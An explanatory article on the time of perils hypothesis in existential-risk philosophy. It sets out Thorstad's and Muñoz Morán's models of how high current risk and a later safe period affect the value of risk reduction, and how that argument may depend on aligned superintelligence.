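# The time of perils hypothesis and its dependence on aligned superintelligence

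## What is the time of perils hypothesis?

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the danger of human extinction, and of other disasters just as final, is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity survives until then. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Philosophers took up the idea because it affects how much good people do when they work to prevent such disasters, for instance by regulating biological weapons or making artificial intelligence safe.

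If every century carries a 20% chance of a disaster from which humanity never recovers, the chance of surviving five centuries is about 33%, ten about 11%, and twenty about 1%. Preventing the disaster this century would then probably save only a short future, because the same danger returns in every later century. Yet the usual case for preventing extinction rests on the enormous number of people who could live over the next millions of years, and if the danger keeps returning, nearly all of them will probably never live. Anyone who believes both that the danger is high and that averting it has astronomical value therefore also seems to need to believe that a safer time is coming soon.

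The philosopher David Thorstad examined this puzzle in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to reconcile the two beliefs, but that the arguments for it are weak.

### From Sagan to Ord

Sagan came to the subject through nuclear war. Writing in 1983 about its effects on the climate, he estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about a century, and a typical span of ten million years for a successful species. He described the time of perils a decade later in *Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan 1994), which imagines a course of events that many planets might share. Life appears, then intelligence, then technology, and the inhabitants find that knowledge of nature lets them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations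 limit what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

Sagan thought that Earth had entered this stage. He noted that engineers built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not grasp the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. Similarly, industry had been making chlorofluorocarbons for decades before researchers discovered in 1974 that these gases attack the ozone layer. He expected more such dangers, some perhaps worse. He thought the root cause was that humans had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

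Sagan also gave the idea its two-part structure, in which a dangerous period is followed by a safer one. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had estimated that humanity would last between 12 years and 8 million years more, using only its age so far and the assumption that the present is an ordinary moment in the life of the species. Sagan replied that the present is not ordinary, because for the first time a species can destroy itself or leave its planet. He inferred that the near future is more dangerous than Gott's method implies and that the long run is safer for those who reach it.

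The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit explained what is at stake. In 1984, he asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will have survived its most dangerous period. He did not quantify the danger or the safety that would follow.

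In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave numerical estimates of the danger. He also named the safe state that would come after it "existential security". In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he described this as a future in which existential risk is low and stays low. To get there, people have to deal with the current risks and also build the norms, treaties and institutions that keep new ones under control. He expected the second task to take decades. His route is political, and his definition of existential security does not involve superintelligent machines.

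Writers define the hypothesis in slightly different ways. In Thorstad's paper, risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post summarising the paper for general readers, he describes the later risk as "permanently low", which is a stronger claim and closer to what the puzzle requires. *Time of perils*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the hypothesis more loosely as the claim that we are living through a period of unusually high existential risk. That definition does not mention the later fall in risk, without which the hypothesis does nothing to solve the puzzle.

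### The terms of the debate

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" where most later writers speak of humanity. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a permanent world tyranny. Parfit's first war kills billions but would probably not count, because the survivors could rebuild. *Existential risk* is the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the models in this debate, it is a probability per century.

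*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when we choose what to do. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of it. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and most of its benefit falls there. Longtermists often give preventing existential catastrophe as their leading example.

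Thorstad defines *existential risk pessimism* as the view that existential risk this century is very high, and uses 20% as his working figure. He defines the *astronomical value thesis* as the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value. He shows that pessimism tends to undermine the thesis, even when he grants his opponents' assumptions that we should maximise expected value and that future lives count. This is surprising because many people hold both views, and it usually makes sense to do more about a likely threat than an unlikely one.

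*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the goals that someone intends it to have, even if that person is a dictator.

### How high is the risk?

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* have become the standard statement of pessimism. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. In 2024 he revisited four of the dangers and said how he thought each risk had changed.

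| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Direction by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |

Unaligned AI makes up about three fifths of the total risk, while all natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, come to one in ten thousand. This imbalance matters for any account of how the time of perils ends, because eliminating every danger except AI would still leave a risk of around one in ten per century. Eliminating only asteroids and volcanoes would barely reduce the total.

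These are one careful person's best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Other guesses from the same circles are similar or higher. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisational collapse by 2100 at 50%, though a collapse from which people recover would not be an existential catastrophe.

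In his 2024 talk, Ord declined to give new risk estimates but said that none had changed very much. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways and partly because climate scientists had narrowed their range for how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia close to its end and a major funder gone from the field. On AI, he saw changes in both directions. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

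Ord's later remarks concern the strength of the evidence and the timing more than the size of the risk. In *The Precipice* he had called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of the major risks in the book. When an interviewer quoted this to him in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said it was "certainly less speculative now", but granted that some able researchers still think the worry is overblown. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred. Podcast notes by The Generalist still give his odds for the century as roughly one in six. His 2020 estimates appear to be his last full set.

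### The hinge of history

People easily confuse the time of perils hypothesis with the claim that we live at the hinge of history. The hinge claim is that people alive now can affect the long-run future far more than people at most other times can. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high for a while and then low. Sagan combined the two, writing "Our leverage on the future is high just now" a few lines before his passage on perils. Parfit did too, since his hinge of history is also the period of greatest danger. MacAskill later devoted a chapter to the hinge claim, published in 2022.

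A century can be unusually influential without being a time of perils, and vice versa. If this century's governments wrote a world constitution that lasted for ten thousand years, while engineered diseases continued to pose a 20% existential risk every century, the people who wrote it would be extraordinarily influential even though risk never fell. We would be in a time of perils but have little influence if risk were high today and would fall within two centuries whatever anyone did, because cheap defences against every serious threat were on their way, and nobody alive could do much about the danger in the meantime.

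The two claims support each other if risk is about to fall permanently and people now can improve the odds of reaching that point, because their efforts then help determine whether a very long future happens. But their influence depends on this fall in risk. Evidence that the present is influential for some other reason, such as new technology that lets a few people shape institutions for everyone, does not show that risk will fall.

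### The argument in five steps

Pessimism alone gives no reason to expect risk to fall. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people new powers of destruction, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still. As Thorstad points out, the same reasoning could suggest that risk will rise. For risk to fall, something has to stop more powerful technology from creating more danger.

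Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI and catastrophic risk, listed developments that could reduce existential risk in a 2022 comment that the EA Forum entry reproduces. He thought it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Most items on his list deal with particular threats. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation protect against germs, and settlements in space protect against local disasters. Two items are much broader. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI "and many other things", and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. AI accounts for so much of Ord's total that a route to safety that leaves it out would leave most of the risk in place. Thorstad examined growing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement, and found none of them sufficient. He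 set the AI route aside in a footnote as too large a subject for one paper.

With that route put back in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Existential risk is high now. Ord's one in six and Thorstad's working figure of 20% are typical pessimist estimates, and someone who rejects them can leave the argument here.
2. If risk stays that high, humanity's future is probably short. Given the first step, this is arithmetic.
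3. Cutting risk in this century alone therefore buys little, unless risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. How little depends on the model, on how many centuries the peril lasts, and on how much better later centuries would be than this one.
4. The main reason for expecting such a fall is that aligned superintelligence would remove or contain the other dangers, including the danger from misaligned AI.
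5. That reason may rest on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans and history is transformed. If it does, doubts about such growth become doubts about the value of reducing existential risk today. Some pessimists have these doubts themselves: in the interview of July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that self-improvement probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

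## Why might high risk make risk reduction worth less?

The benefit of lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe this century equals the probability of catastrophe removed times the value of the future that the catastrophe would have destroyed. A higher risk increases the probability removed, but if the danger keeps returning, it also reduces the value of that future.

Suppose a programme halves this century's risk. If the risk is 20% per century, the programme removes ten percentage points, and the future it protects lasts five centuries on average, counting this one. If the risk is 2% per century, the programme removes only one percentage point, but the future it protects lasts fifty centuries on average. Either way, the programme adds half a century to the future on average.

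### The Simple Model

Ord developed this model in an unpublished draft. Sittler (2018), who now goes by Thomas Adamczewski, set out the algebra at length in *The expected value of the long-term future* and has credited Ord with the model. Thorstad called it the Simple Model and built his argument on it, first in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) and then in the published paper.

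The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every catastrophe causes extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world, V[W], is therefore

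V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so this is a geometric series, and the right-hand side is its sum. The whole future is worth 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at a risk of 0.1%.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The action raises the chance of getting there by fr, so its value is

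fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of v, the value of one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.02%. Nobody can remove more than all of this century's risk, so no action to reduce it can be worth more than v.

Under constant risk, preventing a catastrophe only postpones it. According to Sittler, halving the risk this century adds half a century to humanity's expected future, and eliminating it adds one century. He quotes Ord's explanation that either little future remains or nobody can do much to change the odds of reaching it, with "no sweet spot between these extremes".

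Many people expect a much larger number because they have a different model in mind, which Ord calls the trivial model. In that model, humanity faces one total risk R of never reaching its full potential, and reaching it has value A. The future is then worth (1 − R)A. Cutting R by a fraction f is worth fRA, which grows with R, and A is immense. Sittler objects that R is very hard to estimate because it covers all the dangers humanity will ever face. He warns that people may mistakenly use this century's risk instead, which assumes that the danger ends with this century.

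### How much is a century worth?

The Simple Model limits the value of risk reduction but does not make it worthless. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a century at the present population contains about 800 billion years of human life. Cutting this century's risk by 1% of its current level would be worth 8 billion of those years, or 100 million lives of 80 years each.

The model matters most for very small reductions. Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. On this model, the action is worth less than one year of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. By contrast, someone who starts from Sagan's 500 trillion future lives and a 20% risk would calculate that the same cut saves a hundred lives in expectation.

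In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable. Some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. In a later paper, however, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common errors substantially lowers the value of this work, possibly by enough to threaten the case for doing it.

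### Counting percentage points

A pessimist might say that comparing cuts of the same fraction is unfair. Going from 20% to 10% may be much harder than going from 2% to 1%, so perhaps we should compare cuts of the same absolute size, such as from 20% to 19% and from 2% to 1%.

Things are worse for the pessimist if f now stands for the absolute amount of risk removed, so that r becomes r − f. The action is then worth fv/r. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. When the risk is 0.2%, reduction is worth 5v per point. The action is still worth at most v, because it can't remove more risk than there is.

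Sittler follows Ord in preferring to measure risk reduction as a fraction of the risk, arguing that the last few percentage points are usually the hardest to remove. Pessimism about the risk then makes no difference to the value of reducing it. Pessimism would increase that value only if the same effort removed a larger fraction of a high risk than of a low one. That may be true of a danger that everyone has neglected, but it does not follow from the risk being high.

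### Better centuries to come

The assumption that all centuries are equally valuable is too simple, because future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow from one century to the next. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and with quadratic growth, a hundred times as much.

As before, an action that affects only this century's risk is worth fr multiplied by V[W]/(1 − r), the value of the future if humanity survives this century. With linear growth, V[W] is v(1 − r)/r², so a relative cut in risk is worth fv/r. With quadratic growth, V[W] is v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³, so the same relative cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

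| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises the value of risk reduction for both optimists and pessimists, but far more for optimists. The optimist's figure is 100 times the pessimist's under linear growth and about 11,000 times under quadratic growth. This is because growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity will probably never reach if it faces a 20% risk every century.

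The philosopher Christian Tarsney has considered a case for cubic growth, in which settlers leave Earth in all directions at a fixed speed and fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that value would grow like this. Demographers' best models project a shrinking population, and even a spacefaring society would need an unusual devotion to expansion to keep settling in every direction for many centuries. The expansion would also have to start soon to help the pessimist.

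Exponential growth gives a different result. If each century is worth 25% more than the last, growth exactly offsets a 20% risk per century, and the expected value of the future is infinite. This requires growth of only about 0.22% per year, much slower than recent economic growth, but it has to continue forever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that someone a million times richer than he is does not have a million times his well-being.

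More realistically, value might grow very fast for a while and then level off. A reader raised this possibility when Thorstad presented his models on the EA Forum, suggesting that later centuries could be more than a billion times as valuable as this one if value depends on how much energy a civilisation uses. Thorstad replied that he had not modelled this kind of growth, and that even an astronomically valuable future may count for little if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it.

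The value of reducing risk now depends on when the boom comes. Suppose value jumps to a million times today's level and stays there, and risk remains at 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 80,000v if the boom begins next century, 1,150v if it begins after 20 centuries, and 1.5v if it begins after 50. A pessimist who expects an enormous boom very soon can therefore argue that reducing risk now has astronomical value, even if risk stays high in every later century.

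In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán found a similar effect when value grows along a smooth curve that levels off. He calculated the value of cutting extinction risk by one ten-thousandth for a single year, assuming a constant risk of about 20% per century. The cut is worth about 53 minutes of the present world's existence if value never grows, and 36 years with his growth curve. This is an important exception to Thorstad's claim that growth alone is unlikely to make risk reduction highly valuable when risk is high, though it requires confidence in a boom that has not happened yet.

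### Lowering the risk in every century

The Simple Model also assumes that what people do today affects only this century's risk. But they might found institutions that protect their descendants too. Sittler reports that Ord saw several ways this could happen. For example, lessons from nuclear arms control might carry over to later weapons, and early research on existential risk could help future generations decide which dangers to tackle first.

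Thorstad shows that even effects lasting several centuries are not enough. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv. He then considers an action that cuts risk by a fraction f in every century forever. The world is worth v/r − v before the action and v/((1 − f)r) − v after it, and the difference is

(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

At a risk of 20%, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of v, while permanently cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as f approaches 1, so ending all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do so.

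Pessimism looks less damaging if the aim is to reach a particular level of safety. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, Harris notes that permanently lowering risk to a given level is worth about the same wherever it starts. Reaching 0.1% per century is worth 995v starting from 20% and 950v starting from 2%. But starting from 20% requires removing 99.5% of the risk, compared with 95% when starting from 2%, so the pessimist needs a larger proportional reduction to gain nearly the same value.

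Muñoz Morán studied risk reductions that last for a limited time. With constant value and risk, his small cut in risk is worth about 42 hours if it lasts 50 years, 11 days if it lasts 500, and 16 days if it lasts 2,000. Extending the cut adds less and less value because humanity, on these assumptions, survives only about 450 years on average, so it would probably die out before it could benefit from protection in the year 4000. He suspects that few actions lower risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change.

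People alive now might also have lasting effects on how *good* later centuries are. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that they could, for instance because values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in. The Simple Model leaves out such effects. If they exist, they could give longtermists another reason to care about the present, but they would make preventing extinction more valuable only if they made the future longer or better.

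### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Not every existential catastrophe would cause human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad posted on the EA Forum, makes the related point that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and that survivors might live on for a very long time. Thorstad leaves these cases out of his models, and says in a footnote that, on many natural assumptions, including them would not make risk reduction more important.

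A small extension of the Simple Model supports him. Suppose the period after a catastrophe has some fixed total value, good or bad. Under constant risk, the catastrophe happens sooner or later whatever people do this century, so that value is the same either way, and cutting this century's risk is still worth fv. The result changes if risk eventually falls, because preventing a tyranny this century might then mean it never happens.

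### Does risk stay constant?

The assumption of constant risk matters most, and critics have challenged it on several grounds. Sittler thinks that whether risk stays constant depends on where it comes from. If it comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, then a humanity that had survived another thousand centuries would almost certainly have brought them under control, and risk would have fallen. But Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If the urn never runs out, every century brings new draws, and constant risk is more plausible. Even with a finite urn, if humanity had to get through 500 technologies that each carried an independent 1% risk, its chance of surviving them all would be less than 1%.

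The critique on the EA Forum also distinguishes risks that last as long as a situation does from risks that come with a transition. Nuclear war remains a risk for as long as nuclear weapons exist, but the danger from building superintelligence may mostly pass once humanity has survived the transition. If so, treating both kinds as constant would exaggerate how quickly humanity is likely to die out.

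Another objection is that the risks in different centuries are not independent, because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose we think it equally likely that we live in a dangerous world, with a risk of 38% per century, or a safe one, with a risk of 2%. We would then estimate this century's risk at 20%. Anyone alive after five centuries should think they probably live in the safe world, and would estimate the sixth century's risk at about 5%.

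This objection is correct about how estimates should change, but it supports the pessimist's case less than it seems to. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the dangerous world and 0.1v in the safe one, so it is worth 0.1v even if we don't know which world we are in. Multiplying the average risk removed by the average length of the future gives about 0.53v only because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The value is larger only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

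A reader of Thorstad's post argued that risk will fall because societies will spend more on avoiding extinction as they grow richer and have more to lose, until further spending is no longer worth the cost. Thorstad agreed that this could happen but wanted to see a model of how spending lowers risk. He pointed out that humanity has no chance of surviving forever unless risk keeps falling fast enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which safety research lowers risk exponentially, but Thorstad said it does not explain why risk should fall fast enough.

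Thorstad slightly overstated how fast risk must fall when he suggested that in most models the decline must be at least exponential. If the risk were 20% this century, a quarter of 20% the next, a ninth of 20% the one after, and so on, humanity would have about a 70% chance of surviving forever. Still, risk has to keep falling indefinitely, and growing wealth guarantees this only if safety measures keep up with every new danger.

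Another reader questioned whether anyone believes in constant high risk. Ord's estimate of one in six, for example, does not imply that the risk will be the same in every later century. Thorstad agreed that many pessimists expect the danger to pass, and said his paper can be read as an argument that pessimists probably should expect this.

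## How short must the peril be, and how safe the time after it?

Anyone who expects the danger to pass must say how soon it will pass and how safe people will be afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad used a model with two levels of risk to find out what the astronomical value thesis requires. Humanity first goes through a *perilous period* of N centuries, each with a high risk r of catastrophe. If it survives, the risk drops at once to a much lower level, the *post-peril risk* r_l, and stays there forever. As in the Simple Model, every century is worth v and every catastrophe means extinction.

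### The two-period model

Once humanity has reached safety, it lives in the Simple Model with a lower risk. The value of that future is

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

This is 99v if the post-peril risk is 1% per century, 999v if it is 0.1%, and 9,999v if it is 0.01%.

An action that cuts only this century's risk, by a fraction f, is then worth

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE

The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. The part of the formula before the plus sign counts the perilous centuries that humanity gains if it survives: this one, then the next with probability 1 − r, and so on until the peril ends. This part is less than fv, the value of the same action in the Simple Model.

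The term after the plus sign counts the safe future. Humanity reaches that future only if it also survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries, so the action raises the chance of reaching safety by f·r(1 − r)^(N−1). Thorstad calls this term the *crucial factor*, because nothing else in the formula can become large.

Extreme values of N reproduce the two models that Ord compared. If the peril lasts very long, the crucial factor vanishes and the action is worth fv, as in the Simple Model. If the peril ends with this century, the formula reduces to fr(v + V_SAFE), which has the same form as Ord's trivial model, where there is only one danger.

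### A worked case

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. An action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. The chance of surviving both perilous centuries rises from 64% to 65.6%, and an extra 1.6 percentage points of a future worth 999v come to 15.98v. People are also slightly more likely to live through the perilous centuries themselves, which adds 0.02v for this century and 0.016v for the next. The action is therefore worth about 16v. (The penultimate draft of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for this case in the prose, but its formula and its table both give 16.)

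The same cut is worth 0.1v in the Simple Model, so a short peril makes it 160 times as valuable. Even so, its value may not be astronomical. Cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth less than one year of life in the Simple Model and about 130 years with a short peril, which is only one or two lives.

### How the two conditions interact

Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth for perils of different lengths, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the peril ends.

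| Post-peril risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The value falls as the peril lengthens because each extra century at 20% risk cuts humanity's chance of reaching safety by a fifth. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have. The chance of survival is 64% over the weekend and about 4 in 10³⁶ over the year.

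How short the peril must be depends on how safe the time after it is, because greater safety afterwards can offset a longer peril at a fixed rate. When the perilous risk is 20%, a tenfold fall in post-peril risk makes up for about ten more centuries of peril. For example, ten centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.1% give 2.8v, and twenty followed by a risk of 0.01% give 3.0v.

Harris gives the conditions as fewer than 50 centuries of peril, followed by a risk below 1% per century. The case is hopeless outside these limits, but meeting them is far from enough. If 40 centuries of peril were followed by a risk of 0.5% per century, both conditions would be met, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth only 0.1v.

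The requirement for safety is demanding. The risk in the bottom row of the table, 0.01% per century, equals Ord's estimate for natural dangers alone, so a civilisation that safe has eliminated every danger of its own making. Even if it became that safe after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160v.

Thorstad sets no figure for "astronomical", so suppose the action has to be worth a million centuries like this one, again with two centuries of peril at 20% risk per century. Then V_SAFE must be about 62.5 million v, so the post-peril risk must be about 1.6 in 100 million per century. That is more than 6,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. Humanity would last for about six billion years on average after the peril, longer than Earth has existed so far. On these assumptions, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth about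 100,000 lives of 80 years each.

Less safety is needed if the centuries after the peril are more valuable. If each of them were worth a million times as much as this one, a post-peril risk of about 1.6% per century would be enough to reach the same target. With a millionfold jump in value at the end of a two-century peril, the 1.6v in the top row becomes 1.6 million v. Thorstad allows that growth might make the action astronomically valuable in the case worth 16v. But he goes too far in finding it very hard to see how any further change to the model could give the action very high value once the post-peril risk approaches 1%.

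His similar doubt about long perils holds up better. With the same millionfold jump and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the action is worth 16 million v if the peril lasts two centuries but only about 360 v if it lasts fifty centuries.

### When pessimism raises the value

Thorstad's table keeps the perilous risk, r, at 20% per century. If we put other values into his formula, a higher risk sometimes makes reducing it more valuable. When r is higher, the action removes more risk this century, but humanity is less likely to survive the rest of the peril. For a peril lasting N centuries, the product r(1 − r)^(N−1) captures both effects and is largest when r = 1/N.

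The value of risk reduction therefore peaks at a risk of 50% per century if the peril lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five, and 2% if it lasts fifty. The next table compares a pessimist with someone who puts the risk during the peril at 2%. Both expect a risk of 0.1% after the peril and are considering an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the peril | Perilous risk of 2% | Perilous risk of 20% |
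|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 2.0v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 1.9v | 8.3v |
| 10 centuries | 1.7v | 2.8v |
| 20 centuries | 1.4v | 0.4v |
| 50 centuries | 0.8v | 0.1v |

A pessimist has more reason to act than an optimist if the peril lasts up to twelve centuries, and less if it lasts longer. So the common belief that we should do more about a bigger threat is right if the threat will soon be over.

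The pessimist loses this advantage if we compare actions that remove the same number of percentage points of risk. With a one-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%, removing one point is worth 10v whether the risk during the peril is 2% or 20%. With a two-century peril, removing one point is worth 9.8v at a risk of 2% and 8.0v at 20%. Pessimism about the perilous period therefore gives this advantage only if the same effort removes more points from a high risk than from a low one.

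### Other ways to improve the odds

The formula covers only actions that lower risk in this century. We can use the same model to value changes to the length of the peril or to the safety that follows it. The figures below are calculated from Thorstad's model but do not appear in his paper. They start from the worked case, where risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, and the whole future is worth about 641v.

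| Change | Value |
|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth | 16v |
| Cut the risk in both perilous centuries by a tenth | 32v |
| Cut the post-peril risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09% | 71v |
| End the peril one century sooner | 159v |

Some of these changes would be harder to bring about than others. Lowering the post-peril risk requires an effect that begins two centuries from now and lasts forever, and few people can plausibly claim that anything they do will have such an effect.

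Ending the peril a century sooner is worth so much because humanity avoids a century of 20% risk. One century at 36% risk gives the same chance of reaching safety as two centuries at 20%, so in this model a dangerous step that ended the peril a century early would be worth taking if it left this century's total risk below about 36%. But this assumes that the safety afterwards is real and permanent. If the step raised this century's risk and the peril continued anyway, it would only do harm.

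### Risk and value year by year

Centuries are too coarse for some purposes. A law that restricts the computing power available for training AI might last only until the next election, and many people expect the most dangerous AI systems within decades. Muñoz Morán therefore rebuilt the model in years, and allowed both risk and value to change from each year to the next. If r_t is the risk of extinction in year t and v_t is the value of that year, the expected value of the future is

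E(w) = (1 − r_1)v_1 + (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)v_2 + (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)(1 − r_3)v_3 + …

He adds up the value of each year multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of it. To value an action, he calculates this sum with and without the action and takes the difference. He also has to say how long the action keeps working, which he calls its *persistence*.

In his worked example, the risk is about 0.22% per year for a hundred years, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% per year after that. The example also assumes that the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Without any action, the future is worth about 5,117 years of the present world. Halving the risk for the next five years raises this to about 5,145, so the action is worth 28.6 years. Without the 10,000-year cut-off, it would be worth about 45 years.

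He then ran the model for twenty combinations of risk and growth, using his much smaller cut of one ten-thousandth. The table shows the value of this cut, measured in years of the present world, if its effect lasts 50 years.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
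| Slowly declining | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |
| Time of perils | 0.09 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two separate perils | 0.07 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |

The largest figure in the table is over 100 million times the smallest. Within the time of perils scenario alone, the action is about six million times as valuable if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant. Muñoz Morán warns against putting much confidence in any particular estimate, since researchers have very little data to fit such a model to. His scenarios also assume that the future is always good and that extinction is the only catastrophe.

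The time of perils raises the action's value more when value grows faster. Compared with constant risk, it makes the action about 19 times as valuable when value is constant, about 340 times with linear growth, 7,300 times with quadratic growth, and 160,000 times with cubic growth. These factors follow from the roughly 22-fold drop in annual risk. With constant value, the drop makes the future about 22 times as long for those who reach safety, and humanity has an 80% chance of reaching it. With linear growth, later years are also better in proportion to how late they come, which multiplies the gain by roughly 22 again. Quadratic growth adds a third factor of roughly 22, and cubic growth adds a fourth.

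The gain in the last column is smaller, about 48 times, because most of the growth there comes early. Even if humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it has a good chance of surviving to see some of that growth.

These results also assume that the period after the peril is still fairly dangerous. They are consistent with a post-peril risk of 0.01% per *year*, as in his worked example, which is about 1% per century and matches the top row of Thorstad's table. If the risk were 0.01% per *century* instead, the figure for constant value would be about a hundred times larger, and the figures for growing value would rise by much more. The table therefore understates the action's value to someone who expects deep and lasting safety.

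Extending an action's effect beyond the end of the peril adds little value. If the peril lasts a century and value is constant, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 makes the action ten times as valuable, from about 3 days of the present world to 32. Extending it from 50 years to 500 raises its value only to about 76 days, because little risk remains after the first century. Someone who expects a short peril therefore has less reason to look for measures that last for centuries.

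### If the danger returns

Thorstad's model allows only one perilous period. Muñoz Morán asks why there should not be more, and borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea of *great filters*, hurdles a civilisation must pass to last. Advanced AI might be one, and he suggests a dying sun or hostile aliens could be others. On this view, humanity goes through one or more dangerous periods with calm between them, and the time of perils is the special case with only one.

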